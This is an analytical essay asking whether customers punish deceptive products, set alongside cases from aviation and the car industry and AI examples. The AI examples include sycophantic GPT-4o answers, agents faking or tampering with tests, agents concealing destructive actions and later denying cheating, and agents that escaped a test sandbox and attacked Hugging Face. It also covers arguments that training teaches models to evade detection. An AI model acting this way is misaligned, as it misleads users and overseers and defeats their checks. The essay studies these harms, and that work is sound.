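Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal accidents in the United States between 1962 and 1985. Rose (1991) reports their main figures in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of this research. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline lost an average of 1.3% of its share value on the next trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman also compared passenger numbers with those expected without the crash. Crashes had almost no effect on demand while the government still regulated fares and routes. After deregulation in 1978, an airline lost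 the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. That estimate is based on only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant. Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the share losses as quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society.

If passengers punish carelessness, an airline should lose more business after a crash caused by its pilot than after one that was not its fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, tested this by comparing 34 crashes that investigators blamed on pilot error with 22 for which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, airlines lost about 2.3% of their share value in two days. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market did not penalise airlines that were not at fault. *The Flight from Equity* (1987), an article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*,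 had already used an early version of their work to argue that travellers can tell which airlines are less safe and will avoid them.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Rose points out that the estimated loss for blameless airlines was about half as large as the loss after pilot error, but too imprecise to be statistically distinguishable from it. The market may treat the two groups differently, but 56 crashes are too few to show it. Higher insurance premiums account for between a third and a half of the loss after pilot error. Insurers read accident reports as part of their work, so some of the discipline that seems to come from customers probably came from insurers.

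Aircraft makers are further from passengers than airlines are, much as a model's provider is further from users than the firm that deploys it. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. Rose suspects that one accident accounts for much of this average. In May 1979, a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value within four trading days and another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. Yet researchers who checked 18 routes found that passengers did not systematically avoid the aircraft in the following months. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, about a third of the passengers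 who would have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks.

None of this proves that reputation is weak. Rose observes that even a safe airline will occasionally crash, so travellers may learn little from one crash. If travellers would abandon an airline that neglected safety, airlines would be careful not to neglect it, and researchers would see only the mild response to bad luck. But they would see the same mild response if travellers were inattentive. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage leans towards inattention as the explanation, at least for small differences in safety. He argues that airlines hardly ever advertise that they are safer than their rivals because they expect that passengers wouldn't notice extra safety and so wouldn't pay for it.

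### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike the faults described so far, Volkswagen's came to light without anything visibly going wrong. Its diesel cars are the closest parallel in another industry to an AI system that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

Regulators tested a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers and the driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's American diesels detected these tests from signs such as speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Buyers might have noticed the higher fuel use or faster wear that came with running the controls in full all the time, but they couldn't detect the extra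 nitrogen oxides, and most of the people who breathed them had never bought a Volkswagen.

The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to show Europeans that diesels could meet strict American limits. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with measuring equipment on board. A BMW mostly kept within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests.

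Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems for its diesel cars' excess pollution. It recalled about half a million cars for a software update at the end of 2014, but they still polluted too much when California's air regulator retested them. The company admitted that its software cheated emissions tests in September 2015, only after regulators withheld approval for the 2016 models. By then it had sold cars with this software in America for about seven years.

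According to Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars around 2012. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in emissions-test mode on the road, which strained the parts. They refined the deception rather than removing it, by having the software also check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. The company told owners that the update would make their cars run better. In this case, pressure to fix a fault that customers could see made the emissions cheating harder to detect.

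Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, its chief executive resigned, and fines, settlements and buybacks have cost it more than €30 billion. Lost sales accounted for little of this damage. The group's worldwide sales fell by about 2% in 2015, and in 2016 it sold 10.3 million vehicles, more than any other carmaker. In the United States it bought back or modified most of the affected cars, and the European Union added an emissions test on real roads.

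It is less clear whether such penalties deter other firms. In 1998, seven truck engine makers agreed to a settlement of about $1 billion over software that also controlled pollution better in tests than on the highway. Volkswagen's managers could have known about the settlement but still went ahead with similar software, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to be caught.

The comparison with AI is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so some people knew about it and could have spoken up. A language model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone at its provider intending it or knowing. The provider would be less guilty than Volkswagen, but it might not know what to remove, whereas Volkswagen could have removed its software quickly. A provider can still look for the fault by running surprise tests on its own model, and it has more reason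 to do so if it expects outsiders to run them too.

### Faults that stayed inside the company

General Motors (GM) customers were in effect deceived about a faulty ignition switch, although the company hadn't planned a deception. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, turned too easily, so a knock or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. GM engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but the company treated this as an inconvenience and turned down a repair that would have cost about a dollar a car. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made the old fault very hard to trace.

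In 2013, an engineer working on a lawsuit for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the change by taking apart switches from different years. Drivers had noticed the stalling all along but could not connect it to the airbags that failed to open. The lawsuit gave someone a reason to investigate and the legal right to do so. GM began its recall in February 2014, roughly a decade after the first complaints, and replaced the switches. Its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 deaths. The company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and about $600 million to victims. Its American sales rose by about 5% in 2014.

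Tobacco companies resisted change for much longer. By the early 1950s researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies spent the next four decades publicly disputing what many of their own scientists accepted. Worried smokers switched to filter cigarettes and later to "light" ones, which gave low tar readings on the official smoking machine. Many of these had tiny holes in the filter that let in air. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or drew harder, and took in much more tar than the machine did.

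Total cigarette sales in the United States kept growing until about 1981. Leaked documents and lawsuits by the states led to a settlement in 1998 worth more than $200 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public. They still sell harmful cigarettes, but they are no longer allowed to call them "light". This case counts most against the view that losing sales is enough to make companies fix a product. Customers cared about the danger and acted on it, but the industry responded by selling them cigarettes that did better on tests without being safer.

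### Boeing's race with Airbus

Expert buyers can also miss a fault if the seller has a reason to keep quiet. In 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing dropped its idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the existing 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

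Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Boeing left MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, out of the pilots' manual. It also didn't tell the FAA officials who decided on training that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than in the original design. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

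After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. This cost Boeing about $20 billion, on top of a $2.5 billion criminal settlement that went largely to airlines and victims' families. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to let pilots override it, and the FAA now requires simulator training. These changes removed the immediate cause of the crashes. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had not put back the bolts, so it is doubtful that Boeing also changed the habits that had led to the crashes.

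Boeing was under strong market pressure, which rewarded delivering a cheap plane early. Airlines would surely have paid to avoid the crashes, but they couldn't ask about software they hadn't heard of. They also couldn't easily switch suppliers afterwards, because Airbus was the only other large one and had a years-long waiting list.

### Self-driving cars and social media

Self-driving cars are a more hopeful example, and a closer one because they run on AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, which has moved cautiously and published a good deal about its safety, leads the field. Cruise expanded faster, had worse safety results and closed. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and investigations.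 Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success.

In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and its owner, GM, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The order of events matters for the argument about lost sales, because California took the cars off the road before riders had much chance to abandon Cruise.

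Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind, so their description of regulation's role as "small but helpful" seems too modest. Uber's case is similar but less clear. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but the self-driving unit was also losing heavily when Uber sold it two years later. For years Tesla sold a driver-assistance system that needed no driverless permit, because a human remained responsible for the car. Tesla is also the company for which Narayanan and Kapoor can't yet say how much its attitude to safety will hurt its business. With only four companies, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if permit rules were the main reason less safe companies fell behind.

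The market still played some part. A company that expects to lose its permit after a bad accident will spend money to prevent one, and so will its investors. GM could have paid to win the permits back but decided the business wasn't worth it. Waymo may have been able to be cautious only because its parent, Google's owner Alphabet, was rich enough to wait many years for a profit.

Social media companies have had no such permit to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor write that TikTok's success pushed its competitors to put more algorithmic recommendations in their feeds. People know within hours which company to blame for a robotaxi crash, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society has had a century to develop standards for cars, and that in the early decades people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's job. The difference is therefore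 partly that cars have been around longer, and social media might come to be treated more like cars.

### What chosen cases can prove

Different examples could make the market look better or worse. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, warn that people write histories of unusual car defects, which have more lawsuits, larger awards and more press coverage than most. They also describe how litigation, news reports, official investigations, recalls and falling sales reinforce one another in cases like the Pinto, so it is hard to say how much any one of them achieved. This is also true of most of the cases here. For example, Volkswagen's customers may have stayed calm partly because they knew regulators were dealing with the company.

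A list of scandals like this one understates the effect of market pressure, because firms that fixed a fault early to protect their reputation seldom make the news. It also leaves out firms whose deception nobody has found, which makes the market look more effective than it is. Without knowing how many firms are in each group, we can't use these cases to estimate how often markets correct deception, or tell whether the Pentium or Volkswagen case is more typical.

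These cases are better evidence of what it takes to discover a fault. A spreadsheet was enough to reveal the Pentium's division error. Exposing Volkswagen's emissions cheating took measuring equipment on a real road, and finding GM's ignition switch defect took a lawsuit and a dismantled lock. The people who found the Volkswagen and GM faults were not ordinary customers, and their reasons for looking did not depend on buying the product.

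## Whether buyers of AI notice deception and turn away from it

People who use a chatbot or a coding agent can read everything it writes, whereas Volkswagen drivers had no way to measure their cars' nitrogen oxide emissions. AI customers might therefore catch deceptive behaviour more often than drivers caught hidden faults in their cars. It is harder to find out whether those customers then stop paying, because AI companies seldom say why customers leave.

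### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

The best evidence on whether buyers notice deception comes from a simulated market. *When Life Gives You AI* reports an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions, ten on each of three tasks. They judged whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten AI systems, and a correct answer earned a small bonus. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

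Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw how accurate each one had been in tests. The accuracy label was useful but imperfect, because a third of the lemons had also tested well. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people faced nine lemons and one good system. They saw a second label for the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

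The table compares how often participants could expect to be right if they delegated, calculated from the study's design, with how often participants in the first six groups delegated.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected accuracy, choosing blindly | Expected accuracy, choosing a system that tested well | Decisions that participants delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
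| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

When lemons were rare, most people would have done better by always delegating. When nine in ten were lemons, almost no one should have delegated at all, yet participants still delegated a third of their decisions. They adjusted in the right direction but much too little. Those who saw no labels overestimated the share of lemons in the best market and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates barely improved with practice.

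Bad systems were easy to notice in the experiment because a lemon did far worse than a coin toss and participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct. A developer whose coding agent fakes a passed test gets false feedback. But the researchers replaced all ten systems after each decision, so participants couldn't return to a good one or avoid a bad one. Real customers know which company they are dealing with and can read what others say about it. The results therefore measure how well people learn from their own use, and a market could do better if customers share what they find.

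The accuracy label didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them pick better systems. With three low-quality systems ("lemons") in the market, the label added about 1.2 correct answers out of ten. With six, it added about 0.8, which nearly made up for the doubling from three lemons. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The people who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. They may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The figure is rough because the group had only 30 people. But if businesses behave similarly, a company that built a provably honest agent would win fewer customers than the agent's quality justified, so it would have less reason to build one.

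### What users report

People notice some AI misbehaviour outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public, mostly on sites for programmers. An AI model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, and nobody has verified them. About 43% of the reports describe agents that did more than the user wanted, 17% destructive actions, and only 6% reward hacking. Tampering with tests appears in 45 reports, or 1.2%.

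Agents may seldom fake tests, but users are also likely to notice a missing folder sooner than a rigged test. This difference in how easily users notice problems is probably at least part of the explanation, given how many false or unsupported claims Yang and colleagues found in work reports.

A suspicious customer can't rely on asking the agent either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all its tests of what models can do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which models must find a hidden piece of text while following certain rules. Across 475 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11% to 14% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9%. Most of the models would not admit it when AISI asked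 afterwards. The two newer Claude models in Ghosh's study did admit their cheating, perhaps because they are more candid or because the way of asking matters.

Another collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to conceal something or avoid detection. The collection includes only cases that somebody discovered, so it omits agents that hid their actions well enough to escape notice.

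### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Users may like a form of deceptive behaviour even when they can see it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

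OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score the models' answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Its automated tests looked good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users liked it.

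OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend people posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd plans, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Lost subscriptions can't explain why OpenAI withdrew the update, because most subscribers pay by the month and the update lasted only a few days. OpenAI may have feared losing subscribers later or been embarrassed, and its published rules for its models also discourage sycophancy. Whatever the reason, the company acted against its own figures on what users liked. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had "focused too much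 on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over problems like this even when the A/B tests look good.

Four months later, customers pushed the other way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again within days, and soon announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said then that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but that is still many people for a product of ChatGPT's size.

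The people who protested may have missed the model's warmth or disliked a sudden change. Their protest doesn't necessarily show that they had enjoyed being misled, since OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version long before. But given the experiment with warm models that Bengio and colleagues describe, a company that responds to requests for warmth has to take care not to bring back the flattery too.

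### Flattery and sales talk

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) gives a clearer picture of what users want. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives.

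Participants who received sycophantic answers about a conflict became less willing to repair it. They also rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They had not had time to find out whether the advice was good, and their stated willingness to use the model again doesn't show that they would pay for it. Still, a company that relied on users' reactions at the end of a conversation would end up flattering them. Bad advice would also harm the friend or spouse in the quarrel, who is not the company's customer.

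El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over shoppers, voters and social media users, with other AI models playing these audiences. In each case the trained models became more persuasive and less honest.

| Aim of the training | Gain | What increased alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Vote share | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
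| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to the models' starting levels, so disinformation may have been rare before it nearly tripled. The results also don't prove that the false claims made the models more persuasive, since a model could become more vivid and more careless at the same time. Unlike real shoppers, the simulated ones couldn't return a disappointing product or leave a bad review.

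In a real version of the sales experiment, the AI company's customer would be the firm that sells the kettle. That firm would get the extra sales it paid for, while the AI deceived the firm's shoppers. If the shoppers never complained, the AI company would have a satisfied customer and no commercial reason to change anything. The firm might even notice the exaggerations and decide to keep them.

### Faked tests in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

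Developers who use coding agents want working code, so their complaints are more likely to push a company towards honesty. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. Developers soon complained about the same behaviour in their own projects. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported that both were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them.

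This is roughly what people who trust the market would predict. Customers could see the fault, they said so, and a better product arrived within three months. But the figure comes from Anthropic itself, and a drop in detectable cheating doesn't prove that retraining removed the cause. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much later model, still cheated in Ghosh's study.

There is also little sign that customers left. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Some developers may have put up with the cheating because no other model wrote better code, and others may have expected Anthropic to fix it. Anthropic would have had its own reason to fix it, because a model that learns to trick its tests during training is not learning to program. So it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the complaints.

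### Cheating rates and what firms buy

If customers avoided deceptive products, the most honest models should sell best, other things being equal. Until recently, nobody could compare many models on the same test. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It reports how often agents based on 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a user asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's fairly broad definition of reward hacking includes both this behaviour and tampering with the scoring.

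| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
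| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, and by most estimates they also sell more AI to businesses than anyone else. This could mean that businesses reward honesty. It could equally mean that rich companies can afford both better models and more safety work, or that a company with many business customers hears more complaints. There are too few companies to tell these explanations apart.

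Comparing models from one company would remove some of the differences between companies. Google sells both Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. If customers cared a lot about cheating, they should move from Flash to Neon now that the rates are public, unless Flash's lower price matters more to them. Gray Swan doesn't publish usage figures for each model, so outsiders would need Google's data to see whether customers are switching.

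A buyer also has to weigh cheating against other risks. Gray Swan separately tests whether an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document, and Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting this. A bank worried about attackers might reasonably choose one of them over a model that cheats less, and that choice would not show whether the bank minds being deceived.

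### Cheap models that anyone can download

Many firms have chosen models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. The best of these come from China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen, from the Chinese firm Alibaba, for customer service, and called it good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 the maker of the coding tool Cursor launched a model without mentioning that it was based on Kimi, from the Chinese firm Moonshot. A developer worked this out from a technical label, and the company then confirmed it.

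Gray Swan's results suggest that such models cheat more. According to a report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), open-weight models from the Chinese firms Moonshot and Z.ai and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among those that cheated most. Firms that buy these models seem to be accepting more deception in return for a lower price, which would weaken the argument that AI companies lose sales when their models deceive.

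There are more charitable explanations. Airbnb and Cursor made their choices before Gray Swan published its rates, and they used earlier models than the ones it tested. A firm that downloads a model can also retrain it, run it on its own computers and limit what it is allowed to do. A customer-service agent that can only look up bookings has few chances to cheat. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to take such precautions, and the savings from a low-priced model might even cover the cost.

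But market pressure might then affect only the deploying firm. People who download a model and run it themselves often pay its developer nothing, so they have no payment to withhold. Cursor's users could hardly have blamed Moonshot for a faked test when they didn't know they were using its model.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must tell investors what could hurt its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a good place to look for signs that the company expects deceptive behaviour to reduce its sales.

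On the cover, Anthropic describes an unusual structure that it calls consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. An investor could take this as reassurance that Anthropic will protect its reputation, but it is also a warning that the company may sometimes choose safety over profit. Anthropic would hardly need to give that warning if safety were always profitable.

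Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If even the provider may find hidden deception harder to detect, its customers are unlikely to notice it.

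Anthropic also says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic is in effect one of Claude's heaviest users, so a false report from Claude about its work can harm the company directly, even if no outside customer notices. This gives Anthropic a reason besides lost sales to fix deceptive behaviour. The incentive is weaker for sycophancy, which may do little damage to a company that mainly wants working code and sound experiments.

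Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that a dispute with the US government, rather than deception, might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic also warns that the dispute could harm its reputation however the court case ends, and that customers might demand extra protection in their contracts. The company has already lost a very large customer over its principles, whereas the cost of a deceptive model remains one possibility on a long list of risks.

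That list is weak evidence, because companies include every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for keeping quiet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls much of the text in such documents boilerplate. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company.

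### Sales figures from before the news came out

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 can't show how customers responded to Gray Swan's tracker, because the quarter ended on 30 September and the tracker didn't appear until December. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the second, even though researchers had by then published plenty of evidence that Anthropic's models sometimes cheat. More generally, a company's past growth can't show that its customers don't mind something they have only just learned. Even later revenue figures may take time to change, because a business with a one-year contract can't easily leave in the first month.

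One news story broke early enough in the quarter for customers to react. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. If businesses quickly abandoned a company whose agents cheat, OpenAI should have lost ground to Anthropic over the summer.

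Mowshowitz describes the reverse, with Anthropic struggling in that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. He attributes this mainly to the quality of the models in practical use, writing that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. His explanation is an opinion. Businesses may have thought the attack had little to do with them because it happened during a test and not in a customer's office, and OpenAI might have done even better without it. But customers did apparently respond to models they found disappointing. One of the disliked versions, Claude Opus 5, cheated about three times as often as Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's scenarios, though Mowshowitz doesn't say whether people complained about cheating.

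## The view that customers reward the appearance of honesty

Customers can punish only the deception they notice, so a company that fears losing sales has good reason to remove the false reports people complain about and much less reason to look for the rest. The reader who raised this objection to Aschenbrenner expected commercial pressure to prevent embarrassments like Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its first users in 2023. But companies would do this mainly by training models on human ratings until the bad behaviour stopped appearing, and the reader doubted that this would keep working in more capable systems. Research on models that behave well only when they are being tested would get little money, because customers aren't asking for it.

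If this view is right, market pressure might leave hidden deception unchanged. Customers would still benefit because they would see fewer false reports. Some critics go further and argue that the pressure produces hidden deception, because training a model against the deception people catch also rewards it for not getting caught.

### When the complaints stop

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a foundation that funds AI safety research, told a story about how this could happen. In the story, companies sell customer-service chatbots that sometimes give false information about products. The companies set up situations in which a chatbot is likely to do this, penalise the false answers and reward better ones. Complaints fall, and some people conclude that "the market takes care of it".

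Later in the story, AI systems do scientific research, and some of them fake data to make a new algorithm look better than the old one. People use the algorithm for a while before they find out. The companies respond as they did before, and again the incidents become rarer. One employee points to a chart that shows incidents plummeting as the models get more powerful. A colleague replies that the chart would look the same if the models were getting better at avoiding detection.

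Karnofsky gives three possible reasons for such a fall. The training may have made the models less deceptive, or better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch them. He compares the problem to the one cycling officials faced when Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests.

Karnofsky says that a model that deceives only when it is unlikely to be caught could still be useful if auditors check enough of its real work. Such a coding agent would deceive a developer who is in a hurry but not one who reads every changed line. Market pressure would then mostly protect customers who already check the agent's work and so need that protection least.

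He admits that his case is far from conclusive, and that training by trial and error might work as intended. His story also ends with AI systems taking over the world, which many readers will find hard to believe. But the first half of it doesn't require AI systems that seek power. Suppose that during training, reviewers always notice when an agent edits a test, but never notice when it adds a line of code that works only for that test. Training will then penalise the first trick and fully reward the second. The agent ends up with a habit that is harder to spot, without anyone having planned a deception as Volkswagen's engineers did.

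### Problems that leaders can understand

The computer scientist Wei Dai makes a related argument about the people who decide whether to release a model. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a release until it seems solved. They may let a release go ahead with an illegible problem unsolved, because the problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot.

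Dai concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. He is writing about AI that could threaten humanity, but the same reasoning applies to a coding agent. While the agent visibly fakes tests, its maker can't sell it for important work. Once it stops faking them, a bank might let it move money, and it would still have any flaws that nobody had noticed. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

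Commenters on Dai's post questioned the assumption that leaders hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. That example counts against Dai, and also against the view that visible failures reliably reduce sales. The same commenter suggested that legible problems might mostly be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would waste scarce researchers' time. Another commenter worried less about false confidence than about the fixes themselves, which the commenter said often make the illegible problems worse. The main example was training on human feedback.

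Dai himself mentions a counterargument from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed that kind of training. Christiano argues that researchers can't solve some obscure problems until they have solved more obvious ones, so work on today's models builds knowledge they will need later. A company that learns why its agents fake tests may also learn something about deception that no customer has complained about. This is more likely if the company looks for the cause of the faking and not only for a way to stop the complaints.

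### Training compared with punishment

Decker's comparison with aviation safety leaves out this difficulty, because a repaired engine doesn't behave better when inspectors are around. One critic answered him with a thought experiment in which slow-witted demons in Hell enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him, each stronger than any demon. When he asks how they will keep control, they say that beatings have solved every problem so far. The critic asks whether Decker's method of patching problems as they arise would work on Decker himself.

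An obvious answer is that Decker wants to be free and an AI system may not want anything. The critic accepts that AI isn't simply like a person, but places it somewhere between people and aeroplanes, because aeroplanes don't work together to deceive a scorer the way OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. That seems fair, but that range is wide, and we can't tell from the story whether the AI systems now on sale are enough like people for the demons' mistake to matter.

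The same critic also compares training to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child might come to see that stealing is wrong, become afraid of punishment, or learn to wait until the parents are out. The parents see the same good behaviour in each case. Nobody knows in detail which of these changes is most like what training does to a model.

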